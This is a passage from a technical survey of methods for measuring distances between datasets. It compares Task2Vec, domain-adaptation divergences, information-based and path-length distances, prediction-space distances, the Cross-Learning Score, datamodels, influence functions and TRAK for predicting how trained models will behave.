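Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, applied the idea to text. For all pairs of 33 tasks, they fine-tuned BERT on a source task and then on a target task, and checked whether Fisher vectors could identify the best source. Their method differs from Task2Vec in two ways. They used the dataset's true labels in the Fisher formula, and they fine-tuned all of BERT on each task before computing the vectors, because this predicted transfer better when data were scarce.

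The table gives the average rank of the truly best source among 32 candidates when the target had 1,000 training examples. A random ordering would give an average rank of 16.5.

| Target tasks | Ranking by dataset size | Average text embedding | Fisher vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and regression | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Sequence labelling | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

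The Fisher vectors clearly beat dataset size, but the text embedding, which ignores labels, did almost as well as the Fisher vectors on the first two groups. The extra computation for the Fisher vectors was worthwhile mainly on sequence labelling, where a model must tag each word, for example with its part of speech. Neither method predicted some of the most surprising successes, such as the large gains that part-of-speech tagging gave on DROP, a question-answering dataset.

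Later comparisons also support using embeddings that take little compute, though the gains are modest. In *What to Pre-Train on?*, Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) found that embeddings computed from the datasets alone chose sources better than brief trial fine-tuning did. In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared tasks by small sets of trained weights instead of Fisher information. Their vectors scored 81.9 out of 100 for ranking sources, compared with 77.9 for random ordering. Dataset size did slightly better than the vectors at picking a single source for question answering.

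Fisher information also takes time to compute. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the running average of squared gradients that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, already keeps for each weight during training. The two quantities differ because Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, while the Fisher diagonal squares each gradient before averaging. For example, gradients of +1 and −1 give 0 if averaged first and 1 if squared first.

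The substitute worked at least as well on average rank. On 22 of Vu and colleagues' tasks, with 21 candidate sources each, it gave the best source an average rank of 6.7 for classification and regression and 5.8 for question answering. The ordinary Fisher vectors gave 9 and 8, and dataset size gave 11.6 and 10.8, which is about what random ordering would give. But when both source and target were question-answering tasks, the substitute scored 84.0 for the whole ranking, slightly below the 84.4 for size. Li and colleagues warn that the rankings are noisy because many sources help about equally. The difference in speed is clearer. The ordinary Fisher computation took over 14 hours for the 22 datasets, while loading Adam's averages took a fraction of a second, although the substitute requires a model already fine-tuned on each dataset.

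### Diversity and alignment of text corpora

*Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied Task2Vec to unlabelled text, with GPT-2 as the probe and the next token as the label. It drew batches of 512 text sequences from a corpus, embedded each batch, and defined the diversity coefficient as the average cosine distance between the embeddings. The coefficient was 0.158 for patent backgrounds, 0.168 for medical abstracts and 0.237 for C4, a large collection of web pages. Text consisting almost entirely of one repeated token scored 0.05. Random tokens scored the maximum, 0.40, so a high coefficient can reflect noise as well as variety.

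Drawing the two batches from different corpora turns diversity into a measure of dissimilarity. Chawla, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance*, subtract it from one and call the result the alignment coefficient:

$$1 - \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(F_i, G_j),$$

where $F_1, \dots, F_m$ are the vectors for batches from one corpus, $G_1, \dots, G_n$ are those for batches from the other, and $d$ is the cosine distance.

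"Alignment" here means only resemblance between datasets. A corpus scores below 1 against itself because its batches differ. Patents scored 0.71 against held-out patents and medical abstracts scored 0.69 against held-out abstracts, while the two corpora scored about 0.58 against each other. The same-data score is the baseline, as with retraining noise, so about 0.30 of the 0.42 distance between the corpora is variation within them.

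Chawla and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2 models on patents, medical abstracts or both, then tested each model on eight corpora. The alignment coefficient explained about 80% of the variance in loss, but the 24 data points come from only three training datasets, and some corpora are harder to predict regardless of the training data.

Their most informative comparison used mathematical statements paired with formal translations. Putting each statement and its translation on separate lines, so that the link between them was no longer explicit, lowered the alignment with the test set from 0.95 to 0.74. It also raised the fine-tuned GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 41.8 to 57.8. The coefficient therefore reflected a change in structure even though the content was nearly the same. But each fine-tuning set had only about 4,000 tokens, so it is unclear how well this holds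 at realistic sizes.

### How much belongs to the probe

The main objection to Task2Vec is that its distances depend on the probe network as much as on the data. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) reports an average distance of 0.188 between tasks from one image collection with ResNet-18 as the probe, and 0.161 with the larger ResNet-34. Miranda and colleagues also measured lower diversity with a randomly initialised GPT-2 than with a pretrained one. They argue that comparisons are still valid as long as everyone uses the same probe.

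That answer works if a new probe only rescales the distances, but changing the probe can also change which dataset is nearest. On the species tasks, replacing ResNet with VGG-13, an older image network, raised the excess error of the asymmetric selection rule from 10% to 38%. On the ten tasks with the most data, the excess with VGG-13 was only 5%, so much of the problem seems to come from small datasets.

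Gao and Chaudhari found almost no relation between Task2Vec distances and the difficulty of fine-tuning. The correlation statistic was 0.03 on one set of tasks and 0.07 on another, while their own distance, which follows the model as it adapts, scored 0.43 and 0.14. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sets contained only four and five tasks, and Gao and Chaudhari describe their Task2Vec baseline as using a model trained on each task instead of a single fixed probe.

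Similarity for a learner should depend on the learner, and Gao and Chaudhari found that a larger network made the same tasks closer. Task2Vec's dependence on a network is therefore a merit, but only when the probe resembles the model that someone intends to train. GPT-2's sensitivities may be a poor guide to a much larger model's. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that Task2Vec ignores the interaction between task and model. Their Model2Vec adds a learned correction for each expert, which accounts for its small advantage in the table, but fitting the correction requires knowing how well the experts perform on other tasks.

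In fine-tuning, the starting model is available in advance, so it could be used as the probe. I expect this would help with transfer, but it would not show the direction in which the weights change.

The Fisher diagonal averages squared gradients, which discards their sign. A dataset that pushes a weight up therefore gets the same entry for that weight as one that pushes it down equally hard. Methods that use the activations of the model to be trained can keep the sign.

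## Distances based on the hypotheses a dataset supports

Measures of "hypothesis-space overlap" compare datasets by the functions a learner could learn from them, rather than by their examples or the model weights they depend on. The term has no standard definition. The simplest version is based on the functions that fit both datasets. Other versions measure how well a class of functions can distinguish the two sets of inputs, or how much a model of one dataset must change to become a model of the other.

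### Functions that fit both datasets

The hypothesis class contains every function the learner can choose, and each dataset rules some of them out. For example, if inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, each function could be a classifier with a single threshold, which outputs "low" below it and "high" above it. If the highest "low" example in the first dataset is at 0.3 and the lowest "high" example is at 0.5, any threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 fits. If the second dataset permits thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7, those from 0.4 to 0.5 fit both datasets. This shared range is 0.1 wide, and the thresholds that fit at least one dataset cover a range of 0.4, so the overlap is 25%.

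Two threshold classifiers differ only on the inputs between their thresholds. In the worst case, training gives a threshold of 0.3 on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second, and the models disagree on 40% of inputs. If each run draws uniformly from the thresholds that fit its dataset, the expected disagreement is about 15.6%. Much of that is retraining noise, since two runs on the first dataset disagree on 6.7% of inputs on average, and two runs on the second disagree on 10%. Subtracting the average of these two rates leaves about 7.2 percentage points.

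Datasets with low overlap can still produce models that agree on most inputs. If one dataset permits thresholds from 0.30 to 0.31 and another from 0.32 to 0.33, the overlap is zero, but the models disagree on at most 3% of inputs.

In the original example, the fitting functions limit the behaviour distance to between 0 and 40%, and how the learner chooses among them determines where in that range the distance falls. A learner that picks the midpoint gets thresholds of 0.4 and 0.55, a disagreement of 15%. One that picks the lowest fitting threshold gets 0.3 and 0.4, a disagreement of 10%. One that picks the fitting threshold closest to 0.45 gets the same model from both datasets.

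Unlike OTDD and Task2Vec, this comparison depends on label names. If someone copies a dataset and swaps the labels "low" and "high", no function fits both versions, so the overlap is zero. But a single contradictory label also makes the overlap zero, so a practical version would have to also count functions that make a few errors.

A more serious difficulty is that large networks can fit almost anything. The usual measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 3 for straight lines in a plane; *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the second example. A network that can produce any labelling of its training inputs can fit any two datasets at once, provided they don't contradict each other. The functions that fit both may differ in any way on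 new inputs, so the overlap gives almost no information about behaviour.

### Telling inputs apart with a hypothesis class

Another approach comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on a labelled source dataset and used on a target dataset with different inputs and few or no labels. If the class of functions a model can learn is simple, many differences between the inputs are irrelevant because no function in the class is affected by them.

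The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ divergence, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) used in *A theory of learning from different domains*, captures the differences that remain. Pick two functions $h$ and $h'$ from the class $\mathcal{H}$, find the region where they disagree, and compare the shares of source inputs $S$ and target inputs $T$ that fall in it. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair of functions gives:

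$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|.$$

For example, let the source inputs be uniform from 0 to 1 and the target inputs uniform from 0.5 to 1. Classifiers with thresholds at 0 and 0.5 disagree on half of the source inputs and none of the target inputs. No other pair of thresholds gives a larger gap, so the divergence, which is twice the largest gap, is 1.

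One can estimate this divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using regions of this kind. If the classifier's error rates on the two datasets are e₁ and e₂, the estimate is 2(1 − e₁ − e₂). It is 2 if the classifier separates the datasets perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. Redko and colleagues use two intermingled sets of points to show how much the divergence depends on the hypothesis class. A linear classifier cannot separate the sets, while a nonlinear one does so fairly well, so the two classes give very different divergences for the same data.

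Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the idea to other kinds of error. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(S,T) = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{S}\,L(h'(x),h(x))-\mathbb{E}_{T}\,L(h'(x),h(x))\Big|,$$

where $L$ is a loss function, such as squared error. If $L$ simply counts disagreements, the discrepancy is half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ divergence.

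The discrepancy can be zero for datasets with different inputs. If the class contains only lines through the origin, $h(x)=wx$, the mean squared difference between two of them is $(w-w')^2$ times the mean of $x^2$. A dataset with inputs −1 and 1 has the same mean of $x^2$ as one with inputs 0 and $\sqrt{2}$, so the discrepancy between the two datasets is zero.

Neither measure uses labels. The two threshold datasets above have the same uniform inputs, so their divergence is zero even though models trained on them disagree on 15.6% of inputs on average.

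For any two models in the class, the disagreement rates on $S$ and on $T$ differ by at most half the divergence. For example, if two models disagree on 5% of a test set, and half the divergence between the test set and real users' inputs is 0.1, they disagree on at most 15% of the users' inputs. This bound extends a known behaviour distance to new inputs, but it requires training both models and measuring their disagreement first.

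### The bound on target error

The divergence was designed to bound the target error of a model trained on the source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda.$$

- $R_S(h)$ is the model's error rate on the source.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the divergence estimated from $m$ unlabelled inputs from each dataset.
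- The square-root term allows for sampling error, and $V$ is the VC dimension. With 10,000 inputs from each dataset and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 0.19 for thresholds. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 it is above 5, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.
- $\lambda$ is the error of the best shared hypothesis: the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single function in the class achieves.

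Only $\lambda$ accounts for the conflict between labels. If pictures are labelled by shape in one dataset and by colour in the other, the divergence is zero. But any function gets at least one of the two labels wrong on every picture, so $\lambda$ is 1. The bound then permits an error rate of 100%, which is the shape model's error rate on the colour labels. However, calculating $\lambda$ requires target labels, which are scarce in domain adaptation.

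An upper bound on error doesn't predict a model's behaviour, even when all the terms are known. In the earlier example, the source inputs run from 0 to 1 and the target inputs from 0.5 to 1. If the correct threshold is 0.6 for both, a model with its threshold at 0.5 and another with its threshold at 0.7 each have 10% error on the source. Ignoring sampling error, the bound on their target error is $0.1+0.5+0 = 60\%$, but their actual target error is 20%. The two models also disagree on 40% of the target inputs. The bound is the same for both because it depends on how often they are wrong, not on which inputs they get wrong.

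A very small bound would be informative, because two models that are rarely wrong must usually agree. But for a class of functions as rich as those a modern network can represent, the sampling term is far too large for the bound to be that small.

Mansour and colleagues prove a different bound, which is sometimes tighter. If the class contains a single function, with 10% error on both datasets, and the discrepancy is zero, their bound is 10% and the older one is 30%. One term in their bound is the disagreement, on source inputs, between the best function for the source and the best function for the target. This is the behaviour distance between two ideal models, but they assume it is small and do not predict it.

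For support vector machines and kernel ridge regression, two older methods that penalise complicated functions during training, the discrepancy helps to bound the difference in loss, at each input, between a model trained on the source and one trained on the target. This comes closer to comparing the models' behaviour, but models with equal losses can still give different outputs. For example, if the right answer is 5, predictions of 4 and 6 have the same squared error.

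When source and target data are mixed, the source data stop being useful once the number of labelled target examples reaches $V/A^2$, according to a theoretical result that Redko and colleagues describe. Here $A$ is the sum of the divergence, sampling and $\lambda$ terms. With $V=100$ and $A=0.5$, the threshold is 400 examples.

### The extra information in a second dataset

Bounds over a whole class treat every function in it as equally available, but training favours some functions over others. One way to account for this is to measure how much information a model must store to fit the data. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, define the complexity of a dataset $D$ as

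$$C_\beta(D) = \min_p\,\big[L_D(p) + \beta K(p)\big].$$

Here $p$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to labels, $L_D(p)$ is its total log-loss on the dataset, and $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of a more complicated rule. The distance from $D_1$ to $D_2$ is the added complexity,

$$d(D_1\to D_2) = C_\beta(D_1\cup D_2) - C_\beta(D_1).$$

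Random labels show why $\beta$ is needed. With ten classes, each random label takes about 3.3 bits to record, so 50,000 of them have a complexity of about 166,000 bits when $\beta=1$, even though they contain nothing to learn. Memorising a label adds at least as many bits to the program as it removes from the loss, so it isn't worthwhile when $\beta$ is above 1. Only patterns shared by many examples then justify a longer program.

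This distance also responds to swapped label names. For example, one dataset might contain 100 pictures labelled "square" or "circle", and the other might be a copy with the names exchanged. In the combined dataset every picture has both labels, so no rule can do better than even odds, and encoding the 200 labels takes 200 bits. The first dataset alone needs at most about 100 bits, because its labels can be encoded at even odds too. With $\beta=1$, the distance is therefore at least about 100 bits.

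However, a distance of zero doesn't guarantee that the trained models will behave similarly. The distance from a set of 10,000 pictures to any ten of them is zero, but a model trained on only those ten would probably behave very differently from one trained on the full set.

Nobody can compute $K(p)$ in general. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) replaces it with the KL divergence between a distribution over the network's weights after training and one fixed beforehand. The paper approximates this divergence using Fisher information. It also distinguishes this static distance from reachability. Training moves the weights in small, noisy steps, so the probability of getting from one solution to another depends on both the static distance and whether a likely path connects them. Two tasks can therefore be close in static distance but hard to reach from each other by fine-tuning.

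The paper tested the static distance with a ResNet-18 on tasks from CIFAR, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Related tasks were close together, and the distance broadly increased with fine-tuning time. The results are shown in plots without a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how well the distance predicted fine-tuning time. Gao and Chaudhari call the formalism elegant but hard to compute accurately.

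### The length of the path between tasks

Gao and Chaudhari measure the route itself. Their distance is the length of the path a classifier follows as its training data gradually change from the source to the target. The calculation alternates between three steps:

1. Pair source images with target images by optimal transport, and create intermediate data by blending each pair and its labels.
2. Train the classifier on data that move gradually from source to target. At each small step, measure how far its predictions have moved, as $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ between the old and new probabilities, and add up these movements.
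3. Use the path lengths as the new costs of pairing images, and repeat until the distance settles, usually after four or five rounds.

The result depends on direction. From MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs the distance is 0.18, while the reverse is 0.06.

In the previous section, this distance had a correlation statistic of 0.43 on one set of tasks and 0.14 on another. These values are hard to interpret alone because the statistic does not reach 1 even for a perfect match. Comparing the fine-tuning distances with themselves gives 0.61 on the first set and 0.36 on the second.

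The first set has only four tasks, too few for a useful significance test. Even the perfect match had a p-value of 0.09, and the path distance had one of 0.13. On the second set, which has five tasks, the path distance had a p-value of 0.05. Optimal transport distances between the images did worse on this set, with statistics of 0.02 on raw pixels and 0.06 on network features. This supports including the model in the distance, although five tasks are still very few.

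Using path length to compare behaviour has another problem, which is that it counts every change along the way. If a classifier's predictions change a lot and then change back, the path is long even though the classifier behaves the same at the end as at the start.

### Distances in prediction space

It is also possible to train the models and compare their predictions directly. Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, did this for image classifiers. They measured the distance between two models $u$ and $v$ on $N$ test images as

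$$d_B(u,v) = -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_c\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)},$$

where $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that model $u$ gives class $c$ on image $n$. Like the KL divergence, this takes confidence into account. It is 0.0002 for the near-identical pair in the first section, [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49], and 0.25 for [0.99, 0.01] and [0.51, 0.49].

Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on parts of ImageNet, such as dogs, vertebrates or a random third of the classes, with five seeds each. Since these networks have different outputs, the researchers gave each one a new last layer covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The weights for a class came from the network's average features for images of that class. To correct for retraining noise, they divided the distance between two tasks' average predictions by the spread across seeds. A ratio below 1 means that the two groups of runs overlap.

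Progress is measured by the point closest to each model on the shortest path in prediction space from uniform guessing to perfect answers. Training only on dogs, which make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, gave 63.38% as much progress on the whole of ImageNet as training on all of it. Training on 333 random classes gave 92%. The variety of the classes seems to matter a great deal, although the random set also has almost three times as many classes.

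The models also lay close to a surface with few dimensions. Three dimensions preserved 80.02% of the "explained stress", a measure of how well a simplified map keeps the distances between models. Some of this regularity is expected, because most of the 2,430 points on the map came from different stages of the same training runs, which all moved towards the same correct answers. If finished models also lie close to such a surface, forecasting a few coordinates could give a fair picture of their behaviour, but the map might well leave out a rare and harmful behaviour.

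Changing the learner can affect the resulting model more than changing the dataset does. Ramesh and colleagues used SimCLR, a method that learns features without labels, on three pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as birds and cats or ships and trucks. The resulting models were close to one another even though the pictures differed. But SimCLR and ordinary supervised training on the *same* two classes produced very different models. No distance computed from the datasets alone could have shown the effect of changing the learner.

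The new last layer limits what these results show about behaviour. Because of it, swapping label names doesn't change the distance, as with Task2Vec. The distance therefore reflects what the networks have learned to distinguish, but not the names they would have given.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

The Cross-Learning Score, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the original outputs. It averages the extra error that each dataset's model makes on the other dataset.

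With two classes and no noise in the labels, an ideal model for the target labels every target input correctly. The source model therefore disagrees with it wherever the source model makes an error on the target, so the score equals the behaviour distance between the two models, averaged over the two sets of inputs. Sun and colleagues prove that for linear boundaries and inputs spread equally in all directions, the score is the angle between the boundaries divided by 180°, so boundaries 18° apart give a score of 0.1.

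This equality fails when labels are noisy. If a share $q$ of labels is flipped at random, the target model is wrong with probability $q$, and a model that disagrees with it on an input is wrong there with probability $1-q$. Each disagreement therefore adds only $1-2q$ to the error. With 40% of labels flipped, two models that disagree on 10% of inputs have a score of 0.02. A low score can therefore mean that the models agree, or that they disagree but the labels are very noisy.

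In simulations, Sun and colleagues varied the similarity between pairs of datasets with 200 examples each. The score ranked the pairs perfectly in all seven settings (rank correlation 1.000), while OTDD's correlation ranged from 0.035 to 1.000 in the five settings where it applied. The score's perfect ranking is less impressive than it looks, because in most settings the researchers controlled similarity through the angle between the two models' parameters, which is almost what the score measures. They also averaged over 50 repetitions, which removes much of the noise.

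In the test on real hospital data, the task was to predict deaths after intensive care. The score placed six of ten source hospitals in the positive-transfer zone and four in the ambiguous zone. Simply pooling the data reduced the error for all six, as expected, by 4.1% to 7.3%. But it also reduced the error for three of the four ambiguous hospitals, by 4.0% to 4.9%, so the zones hardly separated the useful sources from the rest.

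For deep networks, Sun and colleagues found that the plain score makes transfer look worse than it is, because fine-tuning can repair much of the mismatch between features. They therefore train one shared encoder on both datasets and compare only the last layers. The corrected score classed two of three image datasets as harmful for telling dogs from wolves, and using those two raised the error by 7.9% and 9.0%. But the correction makes the score worse for predicting behaviour, because separately trained models do not share an encoder and the mismatch it removes is part of how they differ.

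### Faithfulness and cost

The table shows roughly what each measure would need for 20 datasets, or 190 pairs. The last column gives the distance between a clean two-class dataset and a copy with its label names swapped. Models trained on these two datasets disagree on every input.

| Measure | Training needed for 20 datasets | Distance after swapping label names |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 190 classifiers that separate inputs | Zero |
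| Extra information | 20 single datasets and 190 combined ones | Large |
| Path length | 380 directed paths, with 4–5 rounds each | Positive |
| Prediction space, new last layer | 100 runs, with five seeds each | Zero, apart from retraining noise |
| Cross-learning | 120 runs, with one model type and five-fold cross-validation | Close to 1, the maximum |

Computing all the path lengths with Gao and Chaudhari's method would take at least 1,520 rounds of training, while 100 ordinary runs are enough to compare the models' outputs. The method is also limited to about 19,200 examples per dataset. It therefore makes little sense as a way to predict behaviour, because measuring the behaviour would take less work. Direct comparison isn't always practical either, as the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues took about 30,000 GPU-hours.

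Sun and colleagues' simulations suggest some caution about the obvious compromise, which is to train small models and assume that the large ones will differ in the same way. On data from a logistic regression, the score was off by 0.026 on average when they estimated it with logistic regression and by 0.068 with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They treat the difference as estimation error and combine several models to reduce it. But for someone who plans to deploy XGBoost, some of that difference may be real, because the two methods learn different functions from the same 200 examples.

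Gao and Chaudhari measured fine-tuning distances between the same five tasks with a small convolutional network and a larger residual one, which allows a rough check of whether the small network's distances hold for a larger network. The statistic comparing the two sets of distances was 0.21 (p = 0.20), while comparing each set with itself gave 0.36 and 0.39. The small network was therefore at best a partial guide to which tasks were close for the larger one.

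## Predicting a model's outputs from its list of training examples

The most faithful comparisons so far require training on every dataset involved. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does the training in advance. Researchers train many models on random subsets of a fixed pool of examples, then fit a simple function, called a datamodel, that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. They can then predict the output for any other subset of the pool without training another model.

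### Fitting a datamodel

Each datamodel predicts one number, such as a classifier's score on one test picture. Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the pool, for example half of it.
2. Train a model on that subset and record its output on the test input.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were present.

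For a subset $S$, the prediction is

$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $\theta_0$ is a constant. A positive weight means that the output tends to be higher when the example is in the training data. The regression uses no information about what the examples contain, only whether they are present.

Ilyas and colleagues mostly predicted the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the model is right. For CIFAR-10, each datamodel has 50,000 weights, one per training picture, so the regression includes a penalty that pushes many of them to zero. Datamodels fitted with the penalty to 10,000 trained models made better predictions on new subsets than datamodels fitted without it to 300,000.

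The same trained models are reused for every test input. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, at about 17 seconds each, and another 2.85 million on subsets of other sizes. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Each actual margin was an average over 100 models trained on the same subset, so the correlation applies to the average over training runs, not to a single run.

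Predicting the effect of removing chosen examples is a harder test, because the regression used only random subsets. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training pictures, such as those most similar to the test picture or with the largest weights, and retrained. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in margin was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. This is close to the test proposed in the first section, since each removal gives a pair of datasets and a measured difference between their models. But one dataset in the pair is always the full one, and on CIFAR-10 the other contains at least 97% of it.

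Small changes to the training data can matter a great deal for a particular input. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, removing 0.4% of the training data, chosen for that picture, was enough to make the average model misclassify it, and for a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 training pictures was enough. A single distance between the original and reduced datasets would be close to zero in these cases.

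### The distance between two datasets

If $A$ and $B$ are both subsets of the pool, subtracting their predictions cancels the constant and every example they share:

$$g(A)-g(B) = \sum_{i\in A\setminus B}\theta_i \;-\; \sum_{i\in B\setminus A}\theta_i.$$

The predicted difference is the total weight of the examples found only in $A$ minus the total weight of those found only in $B$.

Suppose four examples have weights of +0.5, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.4, and the constant is zero. The prediction is 0.4 for dataset {1,2,3} and 1.0 for dataset {1,3,4}, so the difference is −0.6. Examples 1 and 3 are in both datasets, so their weights cancel, leaving example 2's weight minus example 4's, or −0.2 − 0.4.

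Every test input has its own weights, so the same pair of datasets can differ a lot on one input and not at all on another. Averaging the absolute differences over $N$ test inputs gives a single distance:

$$D(A,B)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_{i\in A\setminus B}\theta_{ji}-\sum_{i\in B\setminus A}\theta_{ji}\Big|,$$

where $\theta_{ji}$ is the weight of example $i$ for test input $j$. If two examples have the same weights for every test input, replacing one with the other leaves the distance at zero, however different they look.

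Two datasets can produce models with different margins but the same answers. In the example, the average margins of 0.4 and 1.0 are both positive, so the average model is right with either dataset. Suppose the margins of individual runs are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Then about 66% of runs on the first dataset are right, and 84% on the second. If we pick one run from each dataset, exactly one of the two will be right about 39% of the time, but only about 3.5 percentage points of that is excess disagreement, and the rest is retraining noise.

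### Limits

A datamodel can compare two datasets only if both come from the pool it was fitted on, because it has no weights for other examples. To compare last year's fine-tuning data with a newly written set, someone would have to pool the two and train models on random mixtures.

Pooling allows a comparison that OTDD and Task2Vec fail at. If the pool contains each picture twice, once labelled "square" and once "circle", the two copies can have opposite weights, and the distance between the datasets with swapped label names can be large. But random halves of this pool contain a mix of contradictory labels. A consistently labelled dataset is unlike anything used in the regression, so the prediction for it is an extrapolation.

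The sum also treats each example's effect as independent of the others. Suppose a model gets a test question right (output 1) if its training data contain at least one of two duplicate examples, and wrong (output 0) otherwise. A linear datamodel fitted to random halves of the pool gives each duplicate a weight of 0.5, so it predicts that removing one copy from the full pool will lower the output by 0.5. The output actually stays at 1 because the other copy is still there.

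If the model instead needs both of two complementary examples to answer correctly, each again has a weight of 0.5, but removing one from the full pool lowers the output by 1. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that quite different joint effects can produce identical individual scores, so adding up the scores discards information.

The weights also depend on the size of the random subsets. When each subset contains 75% of the training examples, each duplicate has a weight of 0.25, because the other copy is usually present. When each subset contains 10%, the weight is 0.9. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted at different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

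Finally, the weights hold only for the learner that produced them.

### Comparing learners on the same data

*MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) used that dependence to compare two learners by fitting datamodels for each on the same training set. For each test input, it scaled the two weight vectors to equal length and subtracted from the first its component in the direction of the second. The remainder showed which training examples influenced the first learner's output but not the second's.

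They then looked for patterns shared by many test inputs and inspected the pictures that best matched each pattern. They added any obvious feature these pictures had in common to other pictures and measured how much the models' confidence in a class changed.

| Learners compared | Feature added | Class | Change with first learner | Change with second learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without random crops and flips | Spider web | Spider | +15% | +1% |
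| Trained from scratch and pretrained on ImageNet | Yellow patch | Landbird | +12% | −4% |
| Smaller and larger learning rate | Window-like pattern | Truck | +7% | +2% |

In the first row, random crops and flips raised accuracy from 81% to 89% but also made the models rely more on webs to recognise spiders. Removing the pictures of spiders on webs would probably change these models more than those trained without crops and flips. The distance between two datasets can therefore depend on the learner.

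### Influence functions and TRAK

Few people can train 300,000 models. Data attribution methods estimate the weights from one trained model or a handful of them, and the classic tool is the influence function. It estimates how an output $f$ would respond if one training example counted slightly less:

$$\tau_i = \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i.$$

Here $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient describes the direction in which the example pulls the model's weights. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat, and $\nabla f$ converts that change into a change in output. Removing the example from a dataset of $N$ changes the output by about $\tau_i/N$.

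For example, a model with a single weight, trained with half the squared error as its loss, learns the average of its data. With the data 0, 2, 4 and 10, the weight is 4. The gradient for the last example is $4-10=-6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the predicted effect of removing that example is $-6/4=-1.5$. The average actually falls by 2, from 4 to 2. The estimate is too small because it ignores that each remaining example then makes up a third of the data instead of a quarter. This error becomes negligible in a large dataset.

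Neural networks cause two further problems. The Hessian, like the full Fisher matrix, is far too large to compute for a big network, so practical methods such as EK-FAC approximate it. The usual derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it, which is false for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under weaker conditions, that the influence function gives nearly the same answer as differentiating through the whole training run once training has gone on long enough. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90%.

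Unlike a datamodel, an influence function can score examples from outside the pool, because it needs only a gradient from each example. However, its estimates are reliable only for small changes to the training data.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is another shortcut. It treats the trained network's output as a linear function of its weights, which makes the problem resemble logistic regression. It then represents each example by its gradient and compresses the gradients with a random projection. A standard formula for logistic regression estimates the effect of leaving out each example, and averaging over several trained models reduces noise. On an image task and a language task, TRAK could match the accuracy of datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

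*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) mathematically analyses the error from each step. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot, but the scores still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation. These errors are worrying for a dataset distance, which adds up thousands of scores and needs their sizes to be right.

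### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also proposed the usual test of these methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record each model's output on a test input. The method being tested predicts each output by summing the scores it gave the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and outputs, averaged over many test inputs. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to measure it.

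The LDS uses only ranks, so a method can score a perfect 1 while predicting differences that are ten times too large. It also tests methods on random subsets of the training data, whereas people usually want to compare datasets that differ systematically.

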